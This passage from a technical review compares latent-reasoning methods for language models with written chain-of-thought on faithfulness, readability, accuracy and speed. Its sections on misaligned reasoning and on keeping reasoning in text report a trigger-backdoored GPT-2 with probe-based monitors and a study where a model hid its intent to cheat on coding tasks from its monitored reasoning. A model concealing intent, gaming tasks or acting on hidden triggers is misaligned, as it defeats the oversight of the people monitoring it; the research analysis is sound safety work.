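They changed only numbers that appear once in the question and are used in a single step of the solution. They also required that the results be whole numbers and that neither the new number nor the new answer appear in the original solution. This left 824 pairs.

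The comparison includes PCCoT, a method related to CODI that updates all its thoughts together over three passes. "Correct beforehand" means the model had answered both questions correctly with its own thoughts.

| Model | Follows, correct beforehand (%) | Follows, all pairs (%) | Neither, all pairs (%) | Keeps original, all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 99.9 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
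| FLaRe, stage 1 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 8.7 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 76.1 | 37.3 | 47.7 | 15.0 |
| CODI | 68.4 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| PCCoT | 62.3 | 27.7 | 51.6 | 20.8 |
| Coconut | 19.2 | 7.3 | 63.2 | 29.5 |

The figures for all pairs favour written chain-of-thought because that model received correct steps for the twin, worked out by Ouali and colleagues, while the latent models received their own thoughts, many of them wrong. When FLaRe's answer matched neither the original problem's answer nor the twin's, the model had nearly always got the twin wrong by itself too (98% of such cases in stage 1 and 96% in stage 2).

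The comparison is fairer for pairs that were correct beforehand, because the injected thought had already led to the right answer. But it covers fewer and probably easier questions. Given the other figures, it can include at most 43% of the pairs for FLaRe's first stage and 49% for its second. On those pairs, FLaRe's answers clearly depend on its thoughts, while Coconut's mostly do not.

A twin has the same plan as the original, since changing 3 boxes to 4 doesn't change the need to multiply and then subtract. The test shows that the thought carries numbers that affect the answer, but not that it carries the plan, which the model could take from the question. A thought that contained only "43" would also pass. To test the plan, one could pair questions that have the same numbers but need different operations. For example, the second question could ask how many pencils there are if the shop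 finds 5 more, which requires addition instead of subtraction.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose a test that comes closer to separating plan from wording. One of their four requirements is that two texts with the same meaning should give nearly the same thought, as the two pupils' solutions should. Another is that putting the thought in place of the written reasoning should leave the model's predictions for the following text unchanged. They measure this second property by

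R = 1 − KL(with the thought) / KL(with nothing),

where each KL divergence compares the model's predictions with those it makes after reading the full text. R is 1 if the thought replaces the text perfectly and 0 if it is no better than leaving the text out. None of the six methods they audited met all four requirements, and the three that need no training met none. Their requirements deliberately leave out readability, so a thought could meet all of them and still mean nothing to a person.

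### Why self-training raised accuracy but lowered following

FLaRe's second stage, which trains the model on its own thoughts, made its direct answers more accurate. But following fell from 91% to 76% on pairs where both twins had been correct beforehand. A second experiment, which replaced the thought on ordinary test questions, helps explain this.

| Thought given to the model | Stage 1 accuracy (%) | Stage 2 accuracy (%) |
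|---|---|---|
| Its own | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| The average thought | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| None | 40.6 | 39.3 |
| Another question's | 5.9 | 21.6 |

The large change from the second stage is in the last row, where the model became much better at answering despite being given a thought from another question. Its own thoughts also became more useful, adding 11.8 points over the average thought, up from 7.9. It didn't get better at answering without a thought.

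It is sensible for a model trained on the answer loss to rely on the question when a thought contradicts it, because the model's thoughts are often wrong and training rewards the right answer anyway. If the thought implies 4 boxes and the question states 3, the model should use 3. The twin test counts that as a failure to follow the thought, so a lower score can mean that the model checks its thoughts more carefully.

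Whether the model is checking its thought or bypassing it, though, the thought has become a less reliable guide to the answer for anyone monitoring the model. The table also gives context for FLaRe's high following rate. With the average thought, which contains nothing about the particular question, the second-stage model still reaches 80% of its normal accuracy.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, found a sharper conflict between accuracy and sensitivity in Coconut. They edited the question instead of the thought, changing one link in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other of the two possible answers became correct. Over two stages of training, GPT-2's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But among the puzzles it had answered correctly, the share on which it switched to the new answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. It remained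 accurate when an edit left the answer unchanged, so the edits alone did not cause the drop. It had apparently learned a shortcut that worked on the original puzzles.

Accuracy can rise without answers becoming less sensitive to the thoughts. When Jin and colleagues trained Coconut to write out numerical answers to GSM8K problems, replacing its thoughts with noise changed more answers as training went on. When they had it choose between two answers instead, noise changed fewer as training went on, possibly because that task is easier to solve by a shortcut. FLaRe's second stage and Coconut's curriculum are too different for one to explain the other, but in both cases the way the model reached its answers changed as accuracy rose, and the accuracy curve alone didn't show this.

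### Editing and transplanting thoughts

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger versions of Coconut and CODI, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and counted how often each change to the thoughts changed the final answer.

| Change | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 |
| Turn an early thought towards one from a similar solved problem | 21.5 |
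| Move an early thought one gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1 |
| Use another question's thoughts | 2.5 |
| Use another question's written reasoning | 95.0 |

A well-aimed edit to one early thought changed more answers than removing every thought. The thoughts can therefore influence these models' answers, although this doesn't show that they normally do. According to Chang and colleagues, the gradient step also uses the correct answer to choose its direction. They used both kinds of edit to improve the models by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three sets of maths problems.

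Transplanting thoughts from another question changed only 2.5% of answers, fewer than removing the thoughts did. The answers seem to depend on having something in those positions, but little on its content. In FLaRe, by contrast, another question's thought ruined nearly all of the first-stage answers.

Chang and colleagues interpret the transplant more favourably, as evidence that thoughts transfer a "reasoning plan". They report that 48.3% of transplants pushed the model toward the other question's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If this measure counts how often that answer became more probable, random changes would score about 50%. The probability of the target answer also hardly changed, so the evidence that plans transfer is weak.

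Aswal and colleagues got a stronger effect from a similar experiment on GPT-2. They ran the model on the wrong question but replaced the activations at the thought positions with those from the right question. On GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together brought Coconut's and CODI's predictions closest to those for the right question, but on ProsQA it had no effect. They measured shifts in probability and replaced activations inside the network, so their result can't be compared directly with a count of changed answers.

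All of these models use hidden-state feedback, with no prior and no sampling. The network that reads the question also produces the thoughts, one after another. A training method that lets the network bypass these thoughts may affect a sampled code differently. In MARCoS, Liu and colleagues could change the length or format of a solution by editing the random variable, so a thought can also strongly influence the text without holding much of the reasoning.

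### How readable the thoughts are

To measure readability, Ouali and colleagues checked whether FLaRe's decoded trace contained every result in the reference solution, in the right order. This was true for 46.0% of GSM8K questions after the first stage and 48.6% after the second. For the other latent models, which have no separate decoder, they converted each thought into its most probable token.

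A trace can reach the right answer and still fail the test if it takes a different route from the reference solution. If the reference solution to the pencil problem has 36 and then 31, a trace that counts two full boxes and adds the 7 good pencils fails because it never reaches 36. About 63% of second-stage thoughts decode to the right final answer, and roughly three quarters of those also follow the reference route.

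They then read the twins' thoughts and checked whether the answer agreed. The last three columns below cover only pairs where the changed number alters an intermediate result. For example, changing the number of boxes to 4 would alter one, but changing the number of broken pencils to 6 would not.

| Model | All reference results in order (%) | Twin's values readable (%) | Answer follows twin (%) | Both (%) |
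|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 46.0 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 48.6 | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| CODI | 38.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| PCCoT | 7.8 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 |
| Coconut | 19.1 | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |

When FLaRe's answer followed the twin, the decoded thought showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time. But when those values were readable, the answer followed the twin only about half the time, mostly because the thought went wrong at a later step. Coconut shows most clearly that a model doesn't necessarily use a value that can be read in its thought. The twin's values were readable in 45% of Coconut's thoughts, but only 9% of Coconut's answers followed the twin.

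Dilgren and Wiegreffe got higher readability figures for Coconut and CODI with a more lenient test. They looked at the ten most probable tokens for each thought and used numbers from the question to fill in missing operands. They found a complete valid solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered GSM8K problems and in 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in at most 8%, so the test was not lenient enough to find just any solution.

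Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for solutions without knowing the right one. After guessing a step from the tokens, they changed one of its numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%. This ties the readable values to the question, but they note that it doesn't prove the answer depends on those values.

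Aswal and colleagues support that caution with a control model, which they trained with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the fed-back thoughts. Intermediate results were readable more often at the pause tokens than in CODI's thoughts. A readable result is therefore poor evidence that a method works by its supposed mechanism.

Asking another model to judge is a weaker test still, because a decoded explanation could agree perfectly with the answer without having contributed to it. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), GPT-4o rated how well decoded thoughts agreed with the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones.

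### Why a decoded trace may not explain the answer

In FLaRe, the decoder produces the trace and a separate network, the flow model, produces the direct answer. Neither receives the other's output. When both output 31, the decoder may have multiplied and subtracted while the flow model matched the problem to a familiar type.

The decoder may also have calculated 36 for itself, in which case the trace wrongly suggests that the thought already contained that number.

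The mismatch between FLaRe's direct answers and its decoded traces is easiest to see when it takes a single denoising step. After self-training, its answers are right on 56.7% of questions and its traces on 36.6%, so on at least 20% of questions the model gives the right answer while its thought decodes to a wrong solution. The two accuracies are much closer with 20 steps, so reducing the number of steps to save time also makes the traces less trustworthy.

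One remedy is to take the answer from the decoded reading. The decoder writes the equations first and then uses them as input when it writes the final number, so the equations could determine the result. Ouali and colleagues use the decoded reading only for analysis and training, partly because generating it takes extra time.

Kong and colleagues' 2026 model already writes out its equations and takes the answer from them, so a person can check that 3*12 is 36 and that multiplying was the right choice. But people can't read the thought vector behind the text, and it influences every token. If the vector already contains the answer, 31, the decoder could write 31 at the end regardless of the equations. One could test this by changing 36 to 46 partway through the trace. If the model then wrote 41, it would be calculating from the text, but if it still wrote 31, the answer would probably come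 from the thought vector or the question.

Repeated refitting makes the reasoning even harder to read, because a user of Rethink-30 sees only one trace chosen from 30, not the sequence of thoughts that led to it. Keeping all 30 traces would show which solutions the search tried, but not why one refit switched from adding to multiplying, because that change happened in the gradient steps. Kong and colleagues' experiments measure only accuracy, so it is unknown how much the final trace depends on z.

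### Looking for misaligned reasoning

Arithmetic gives a model nothing to hide. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, studied a case where the hidden reasoning is harmful but the output is not. He started from 12,000 short social situations and had GPT-4o write a moral and an immoral line of reasoning for each. He then trained GPT-2 by a method like Coconut's, with two special tokens as triggers:

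| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral outputs in testing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2 |
| First only | Immoral | 91.7 |
| Second only | Moral | 93.8 |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4 |

The model behaves almost normally when given only the first trigger, although its training paired that trigger with immoral reasoning. Ramjee calls this state "armed" because adding the second trigger produces the harmful behaviour. He defines the state by this effect, so he can identify it without interpreting the vectors.

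He then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. He tested it on a harder pair, the first trigger alone against no trigger, where the outputs look the same. It was right 89.4% of the time from the first latent thought, 71.2% from the fourth and 58.3% from the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee concludes that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it, and that monitors should concentrate on early thoughts.

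The probe may be detecting leftover traces of the first trigger token rather than misaligned reasoning. In both comparisons, that token is present on one side and absent on the other, so a probe that detected its traces would do well on both, and would do worse on later thoughts as the traces faded. A useful control would be a third token, equally common in training, that has no effect on the reasoning. If the probe reacted to the harmful trigger but not to this token, the evidence that it detects misaligned reasoning would be much stronger.

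Ramjee notes that the behaviour was trained into the model, which has only 124 million parameters, and that other architectures may behave differently. The advice to watch early thoughts does not obviously apply to FLaRe, which forms its eight vectors together. A monitor could look at earlier denoising steps instead, but nobody has shown that misaligned plans would be easier to detect there. A learned prior might also help flag unusual thoughts, though a harmful thought that was common in training would not look unusual.

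### Keeping the reasoning in text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for preserving written reasoning. When a model reasons in human language, a person or another model can check the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. On sufficiently hard tasks, a Transformer needs the text as working memory, so some of the important reasoning has to appear there. They accept that this kind of monitoring misses things, but consider it valuable and easy to lose. They want developers to take it into account when choosing architectures and training methods.

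Thought vectors weaken the argument from working memory because they let a model do more sequential work without writing it down. FLaRe's 20 denoising steps take 40 passes through the network, while the same sort of model needs about 24 passes to write its reasoning as equations. A larger model with a similar design could, in principle, work through a long plan before it wrote anything.

Written reasoning can also leave out what a model does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. The researchers therefore advise against applying such pressure to written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* cites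 similar research, in which models whose written steps were supervised kept a strategy but concealed it from the text.

This evidence limits what one can expect of written reasoning, but written reasoning is still easier to check than latent reasoning. When its reasoning wasn't penalized, the model in Baker and colleagues' experiments often wrote out its plan to cheat in words anyone could read. Reading a thought vector requires a decoder or a probe, and researchers must first measure how often that tool is wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Baker and colleagues' work to argue that explanations can help researchers catch models gaming their tasks even when the explanations are not fully faithful.

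Decoded thoughts could suffer from the same training pressure. If developers penalised FLaRe whenever its decoded traces looked harmful, the flow model could learn to produce thoughts that decode to something harmless but still steer FLaRe's answer in the harmful direction, because the answer doesn't pass through the decoder. FLaRe's self-training already selects thoughts by their decoded answers, and readability on the twin pairs stayed at about 81%. That is mildly reassuring, but the selection rewarded correct arithmetic, which did not encourage the trace and the answer to diverge.

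## Accuracy, cost and variety compared with written chain-of-thought

Written reasoning is easier to monitor than thought vectors, so switching to vectors is justified only if it brings some other advantage, such as greater accuracy, faster answers or a wider range of solutions.

### How much computation runs in sequence

A model runs through all its layers 20 times to write a 20-token equation trace, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. A decoder that writes out the trace still does all of this sequential computation. Kong and colleagues' 2026 model runs its decoder once per token, and its search for a thought adds 16 gradient steps per round, each depending on the one before.

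An answer-only decoder replaces the token passes with a number of steps that its designers choose. FLaRe takes 20 denoising steps for every question. Guidance needs two predictions at each step, but they don't depend on each other, so they don't lengthen the sequence. Less information also passes between steps, because a denoising step receives only the question, the time and the 4,096 numbers of the current z, while a model writing a trace can attend to its activations at every earlier token. LaDiR falls between written traces and a fixed number of steps, because it starts a new block for each sentence and therefore computes for longer on longer solutions.

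When FLaRe answers directly, one step is nearly as accurate as all 20. The problems may be too short to need more. Ouali and colleagues count 3.3 reasoning steps in the average GSM8K solution, and a network may be able to work these out in one or two passes.

### What complexity theory says

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) treats a problem as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a result to a later operation. For example, if a shop receives eight kinds of box, finding the total number of items takes eight multiplications and seven additions. Written reasoning does these 15 operations one at a time. Latent reasoning can do all eight multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs, finishing in four rounds. In the pencil problem, the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication, so both methods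 take two steps.

In general, the number of written steps grows with the size of the computation graph, while the number of latent rounds grows only with its depth, the longest chain of dependent operations. The network must be large enough to hold all the parallel results. For inputs of length n, latent reasoning with about (log n)ᵏ rounds can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, a standard complexity class for parallel computation. Written reasoning with the same number of steps stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. Latent reasoning can therefore solve strictly more problems in that many steps if the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally assume.

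Xu and Sato also prove that written reasoning has an advantage over deterministic latent reasoning when the model samples its tokens at random. Such a model can estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which exact counting by deterministic latent reasoning is intractable. It can also sample from some distributions that deterministic latent reasoning can't represent.

The latent models in these proofs are Coconut and looped Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and neither has a prior. A learned prior could supply the missing randomness, because any randomised procedure is a deterministic one that takes random numbers as input, and z_0 consists of random numbers. The second result therefore isn't clearly evidence against thought vectors. The first result isn't evidence for FLaRe, because it allows the number of rounds and the width of the network to grow with the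 problem, and FLaRe fixes both. The proofs also concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find.

### Accuracy with pretrained models

When Kong and colleagues compared small models trained from random weights, their model beat written chain-of-thought, but comparisons that start from pretrained models mostly favour written reasoning. Ouali and colleagues tested three model sizes on GSM8K and three sets of problems from outside the training data. GSM8K-Hard repeats GSM8K's questions with larger numbers. KaVa, one of the comparison methods, updates its latent vectors together over several passes and trains them to match a compressed record of the model's activations during written reasoning.

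| Size | Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K-Hard (%) | SVAMP (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Written chain-of-thought | 59.7 | 17.0 | 61.6 | 98.3 |
| 0.5B | FLaRe | 53.8 | 13.0 | 51.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.5B | KaVa | 46.9 | 10.8 | 50.6 | not tested |
| 0.5B | CODI | 39.1 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| 1B | Written chain-of-thought | 62.5 | 14.7 | 66.5 | 97.8 |
| 1B | FLaRe | 59.1 | 13.7 | 58.8 | 98.3 |
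| 1B | KaVa | 56.5 | 12.7 | 58.9 | not tested |
| 1B | CODI | 55.6 | 12.8 | 61.1 | 96.1 |
| 3B | Written chain-of-thought | 72.4 | 20.8 | 73.4 | 98.3 |
| 3B | FLaRe | 65.2 | 15.2 | 66.2 | 99.4 |
| 3B | KaVa | 65.7 | 15.2 | 72.7 | not tested |
| 3B | CODI | 59.5 | 14.9 | 71.2 | 99.4 |

FLaRe trails written reasoning on GSM8K by 5.9, 3.4 and 7.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, so the gap doesn't shrink steadily with size. MultiArith is so easy that it doesn't separate the two larger models. FLaRe does worst on SVAMP. Ouali and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant numbers, which appear in nearly half of SVAMP's questions but are rare in FLaRe's training set, GSM8K-Aug. But CODI was also trained on GSM8K-Aug and beats FLaRe on SVAMP at 1B and 3B, so the cause may have more to do with FLaRe's latent thoughts than with its training questions.

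FLaRe also had more training data than the written-reasoning models, which received neither its extra solutions nor the new questions from its second stage. Ouali and colleagues justify the extra data by noting that ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a language model for flow matching. In one experiment without the extra data, FLaRe's direct accuracy was 51.9%, below CODI's 55.6%. Training the written-reasoning model on the same data would show how much of the narrow gap at 1B comes from the data.

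The baseline accuracy is uncertain. For written reasoning with the same 0.5B-parameter model, Ouali and colleagues report 59.7% and KaVa reports 50.6%. FLaRe's 53.8% falls between the two.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, compared written reasoning with hidden-state feedback. On the same four sets of problems, written reasoning with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 52.8% accuracy, and the best fully latent method averaged 46.7%. Their own method writes the most informative fifth of the tokens in each step and replaces the rest with hidden-state feedback. It averaged 49.1% and used 9 reasoning positions, compared with 24 for written reasoning.

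The tokens it writes are disproportionately numbers. In a test on a larger model, writing the least informative tokens instead gave almost the same accuracy as writing none. Latent reasoning therefore seems to lose exact values, among other things, which is consistent with FLaRe's tendency to keep the plan but get the numbers wrong. A trace-writing decoder conditioned on z could in principle combine a latent plan with written numbers, but Kong and colleagues tried this only when training from random weights.

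### The claim of 97% accuracy at a quarter of the latency

Ouali and colleagues summarise FLaRe as reaching 97% of written reasoning's accuracy at a quarter of its latency. The 97% figure doesn't come from the accuracies above. They timed the 1-billion-parameter models on one graphics card, one question at a time, and used the written-reasoning model released by Dilgren and Wiegreffe.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Time per question (ms) |
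|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 59.3 | 267 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 136 |
| FLaRe, 1 step | 56.7 | 47 |
| FLaRe, 2 steps | 57.4 | 68 |
| FLaRe, 5 steps | 58.5 | 133 |
| FLaRe, 20 steps | 59.1 | 461 |
| FLaRe, 20 steps, decoded reading | 62.6 | 959 |

The claim is based on comparing FLaRe's 57.4% accuracy after two steps with the released model's 59.3%. Ouali and colleagues also trained their own written chain-of-thought model, which scored 62.5%, and FLaRe's two-step result is 92% of that. FLaRe's best accuracy, 59.1%, takes 20 steps, which is 1.7 times as long as writing the trace. Using fewer steps can save a useful amount of time, but it lowers accuracy.

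The decoded reading matches the better of the written baselines, but it takes 3.6 times as long as written reasoning and needs a 3-billion-parameter decoder as well as the 1-billion-parameter flow model. A 3-billion-parameter model that writes its reasoning scores 72.4%.

The time saved also depends on the length of the trace and how busy the hardware is. The written model here generates about 28 tokens per question, nearly all of them equations. At the same speed, a prose trace of 59 tokens would take about 570 ms, so even 20 denoising steps would be faster. FLaRe's advantage would probably shrink on a server that answers many questions at once. Two guided steps process eight vectors four times, or 32 positions, which takes about as much arithmetic as generating 28 tokens. FLaRe is faster because it processes several positions at once, while generating a single token leaves much of the graphics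 card idle. A busy server already uses that idle capacity for other users' questions.

PLaT saves less time. Wang and colleagues measured 238 ms per question with GPT-2, compared with 350 ms for written reasoning. After each latent vector, the decoder checks whether the next words begin "The answer is:", and skips the rest of the segment if they don't. A single sampled answer from PLaT is right 18.4% of the time, compared with 35.3% for written reasoning. The number of passes is a poor guide to speed, since CODI and Coconut both made six, but CODI took 240 ms and Coconut took 101 ms.

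LaDiR was no faster than written reasoning in Kang and colleagues' own test on MATH, a set of competition problems. With ten denoising steps per block, it took 4.9 seconds per problem, compared with 4.7 seconds for written reasoning, and accuracy was nearly equal. With 30 steps, it took 14.8 seconds and scored 1.8 points higher. Ten steps save no time because a block stands for 22 tokens on average, and ten guided steps take 20 passes through the model, almost as many as writing the tokens one at a time.

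### Why LaDiR's results differ between papers

Kang and colleagues report that LaDiR beats written reasoning on average over seven sets of maths problems. In Ouali and colleagues' comparison, it falls far behind on GSM8K. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Kang and colleagues | Ouali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
| Training solutions | 585,000, in prose | about 600,000, as equations |
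| Contents of one block | One sentence | One equation |
| Vectors per block | 4 or 6 | 3 |
| Denoising steps per block | Apparently 50 | 20 |
| Program | Original | Reimplementation |
| LaDiR on GSM8K (%) | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Written reasoning on GSM8K (%) | 84.9 | 62.5 |

LaDiR has no advantage on GSM8K in either paper. Its average lead in the original paper, 43.5% against 41.3%, comes from the other six sets, where it is ahead by 2 to 4 points each. The largest lead is on a set of only 30 questions and amounts to about one question. Being ahead on six sets out of seven suggests a small real gain, although Kang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. If the main results use 50 steps, as the description of training implies, LaDiR takes about five times as long as written reasoning.

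Model size alone doesn't explain LaDiR's low score in the second test. Moving from a 1B to a 3B model improved written reasoning by 10 points in that test but LaDiR by only 1, to 41.5%. A 3B model that answered without any reasoning scored 39.2%, so LaDiR's thoughts contributed little. A poor fit between the method and the data, or a flaw in the reimplementation, seems a more likely cause than model size. The original training set, DART-MATH, may also have helped LaDiR, because it often has many solutions to the same question. Ouali and colleagues found that such variety helps a flow, but their own collection has much less of it. Running the original program on GSM8K-Aug would help separate these explanations.

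LaDiR's largest gains are on Countdown, which Kang and colleagues tested with four and five numbers. With one attempt, the improvement is just under 30 points, although they claim over 30.

| Model | Four numbers, pass@1 (%) | Four numbers, pass@100 (%) | Five numbers, pass@1 (%) | Five numbers, pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, written equations | 46.7 | 65.3 | 8.9 | 15.4 |
| LLaDA | 51.2 | 75.2 | 34.4 | 45.2 |
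| LaDiR | 76.6 | 96.4 | 38.5 | 75.2 |
| MGDM | 91.5 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 70.4 |

LLaDA and MGDM use diffusion on tokens, without thought vectors. MGDM is a small model trained for this kind of puzzle, and it beats LaDiR on both versions with one attempt. With five numbers, LLaDA gets most of LaDiR's single-attempt gain over Llama. Some of LaDiR's advantage may therefore come from working on the whole solution at once, which doesn't require a latent space. With four numbers, though, LLaDA gains only 4.5 points while LaDiR gains 30, so LaDiR's latent space may help there.

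Countdown is also a hard case for the written baseline. Whether 43+9 is a good first step depends on whether the result can be combined with the remaining numbers to reach the target, and the Llama model appears to have learned to write only the finished equations. Models can also be trained to try a step in writing and backtrack when it fails, as current reasoning models do, but Kang and colleagues didn't test one. They also took LaDiR's solutions from the decoded text, so in this test LaDiR wrote out a trace rather than only an answer.

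LaDiR's programming results may be a better sign of what a latent plan can add, because the model forms the plan and then writes a whole program token by token. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, LaDiR averaged 74.5% on four sets of problems, compared with 69.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the four sets contain the same problems with different numbers of tests, so the four scores are not fully independent.

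### Variety when sampling many solutions

Pass@k, which needs only one correct answer among k samples, can be high even when single answers are usually wrong. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that gets a question right only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. Having one correct answer among many is useful when a program can check them. Without a check, the system has to choose among the answers, and a majority vote would almost always reject one that appears 2% of the time.

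Ouali and colleagues sampled 16 thoughts per question from FLaRe. CODI and Coconut generate thoughts without randomness, so the team added noise to those models' thoughts.

| Model and reading | One answer (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 1, decoded | 61.2 | 77.8 | 64.4 |
| FLaRe, stage 1, direct | 55.3 | 67.1 | 55.6 |
| FLaRe, stage 2, decoded | 62.6 | 77.3 | 64.4 |
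| FLaRe, stage 2, direct | 59.1 | 66.2 | 58.2 |
| CODI with noise | 55.6 | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| Coconut with noise | 36.0 | 40.6 | 34.5 |

FLaRe's thoughts are clearly more varied than those of the other latent models. CODI repeated half of its mistakes in all 16 samples, while FLaRe's decoded traces repeated only 6% of theirs in the first stage and 9% in the second. But FLaRe normally answers directly, and most of the benefit of this variety disappears when it does. Voting over direct answers raises accuracy by 0.3 points in the first stage and lowers it by 0.9 in the second. FLaRe could produce about four two-step answers in the time it takes to write one trace, but these results suggest that voting among them wouldn't help.

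Self-training also reduced the number of different direct answers per question from 2.7 to 1.9. This is consistent with the second-stage model relying more on the question and less on its thought.

Whether FLaRe is more varied than written reasoning depends on which test one uses. Ouali and colleagues found that going from one sample to 32 raised FLaRe's decoded coverage by 17.5 points and that of written reasoning by 10.8. Wang and colleagues, testing PLaT with the same size of Llama model, got a far larger gain from written reasoning:

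| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 50.0 | 86.6 | 93.2 |
| CODI | 54.6 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| PLaT | 36.2 | 68.7 | 80.6 |

Written reasoning reaches 86.6% with 32 samples here, while FLaRe's decoded reading reaches about 80%. One difference is the sampling temperature, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.9 and Ouali and colleagues to 0.7. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable, so the traces vary more but each is usually less reliable, which may partly explain the lower pass@1. A fair comparison would try several temperatures for written reasoning and several noise levels for FLaRe.

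PLaT overtakes CODI somewhere between 32 and 64 samples, but written reasoning beats both by a wide margin at 128. Wang and colleagues suggest using PLaT to supply candidates for a verifier. By these figures, written reasoning would supply better candidates, though more slowly. PLaT has no prior, so the table doesn't measure what a prior over plans would add.

When Kang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, the average pass@100 of written reasoning rose from 42.6% to 48.8%, but its pass@1 fell from 41.3% to 38.4%. LaDiR scored 52.0% on pass@100 and 43.5% on pass@1, so it was more varied without being less accurate, which would be an advantage of sampling latent thoughts.

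The coverage figures for MATH need checking, however, because Kang and colleagues report two different sets. In their main results, written reasoning reaches at most 52.5% with 100 attempts and LaDiR reaches 63.7%. In their timing comparison, the figures are 89.0% and 92.8%. The 52.5% looks too low for an 8-billion-parameter model, since Wang and colleagues' much smaller written-reasoning model reached 77.7% on 500 MATH problems with 128 attempts. If the timing figures are correct, LaDiR's lead falls from about 11 points to 4.

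### More denoising steps

A denoising model can use more compute on a question by taking more, smaller steps. FLaRe's decoded reading depends heavily on the number of steps, but with five the second-stage model already reaches 60.8%, within two points of its result with twenty. The direct reading gains only 2.4 points between one step and twenty. Going from twenty steps to 40 doesn't meaningfully improve either reading. Extra steps make the thought a more accurate sample from the prior, so they stop helping once the sample is accurate.

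FLaRe tolerates extra steps better than some deterministic methods. PCCoT, trained with three passes over its latent vectors, drops from 54.1% to 42.8% accuracy when it makes twelve. CODI loses about a percentage point with twice its usual number of thoughts, and Coconut's accuracy stays flat.

LaDiR appears to benefit from extra steps for longer. Its average over the seven maths benchmarks rises by 11.7 points between 5 and 10 steps, and by another 9.8 between 10 and 50. Given the main average of 43.5%, this implies a score of about 34% at 10 steps, well below that of written reasoning. In the timing test on MATH, however, 10 steps were enough to match written reasoning.

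Ouali and colleagues also tried using more vectors for longer solutions, with 8, 12 or 16 per thought. The best version only matched the accuracy of a fixed eight vectors, at 60.1% in the decoded reading. GSM8K-Aug is a poor test of this idea because its traces are short, with half fitting in 21 tokens and 90% in 35.

### Longer problems and larger models

For harder problems, Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models on long mathematical solutions and tested them on MATH-500. In the PLaT-16 version, each latent vector covers up to 16 tokens.

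| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 16.2 | 77.7 |
| CODI | 7.7 | 38.7 |
| PLaT-16 | 2.5 | 44.8 |
| Coconut | 5.2 | 27.6 |

The latent methods trail written reasoning by much more here than on GSM8K. CODI roughly matches written reasoning on arithmetic, but here its single-sample accuracy is less than half as high. All of these latent methods are deterministic, so the results don't rule out that a learned prior would do better, but they show that success on short equations may not carry over.

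Wang and colleagues also used two sets of 30 problems from the AIME, an American math competition. With 128 attempts per problem, PLaT-16 solved 11.7% of the 2024 problems and 16.7% of the 2025 ones, compared with 15.0% and 20.0% for written reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses per problem would solve about 12% of the problems, and these scores are too close to that to compare the methods.

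Long solutions also make training harder. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that MATH solutions are free-form prose with no marked steps, which rules out methods that match one thought to each step. FLaRe avoids this problem by encoding the whole trace, but a code of eight vectors was already too small for most of the short prose traces. A solution of several thousand tokens would need either a much larger code, which is harder to generate, or many blocks, which take longer.

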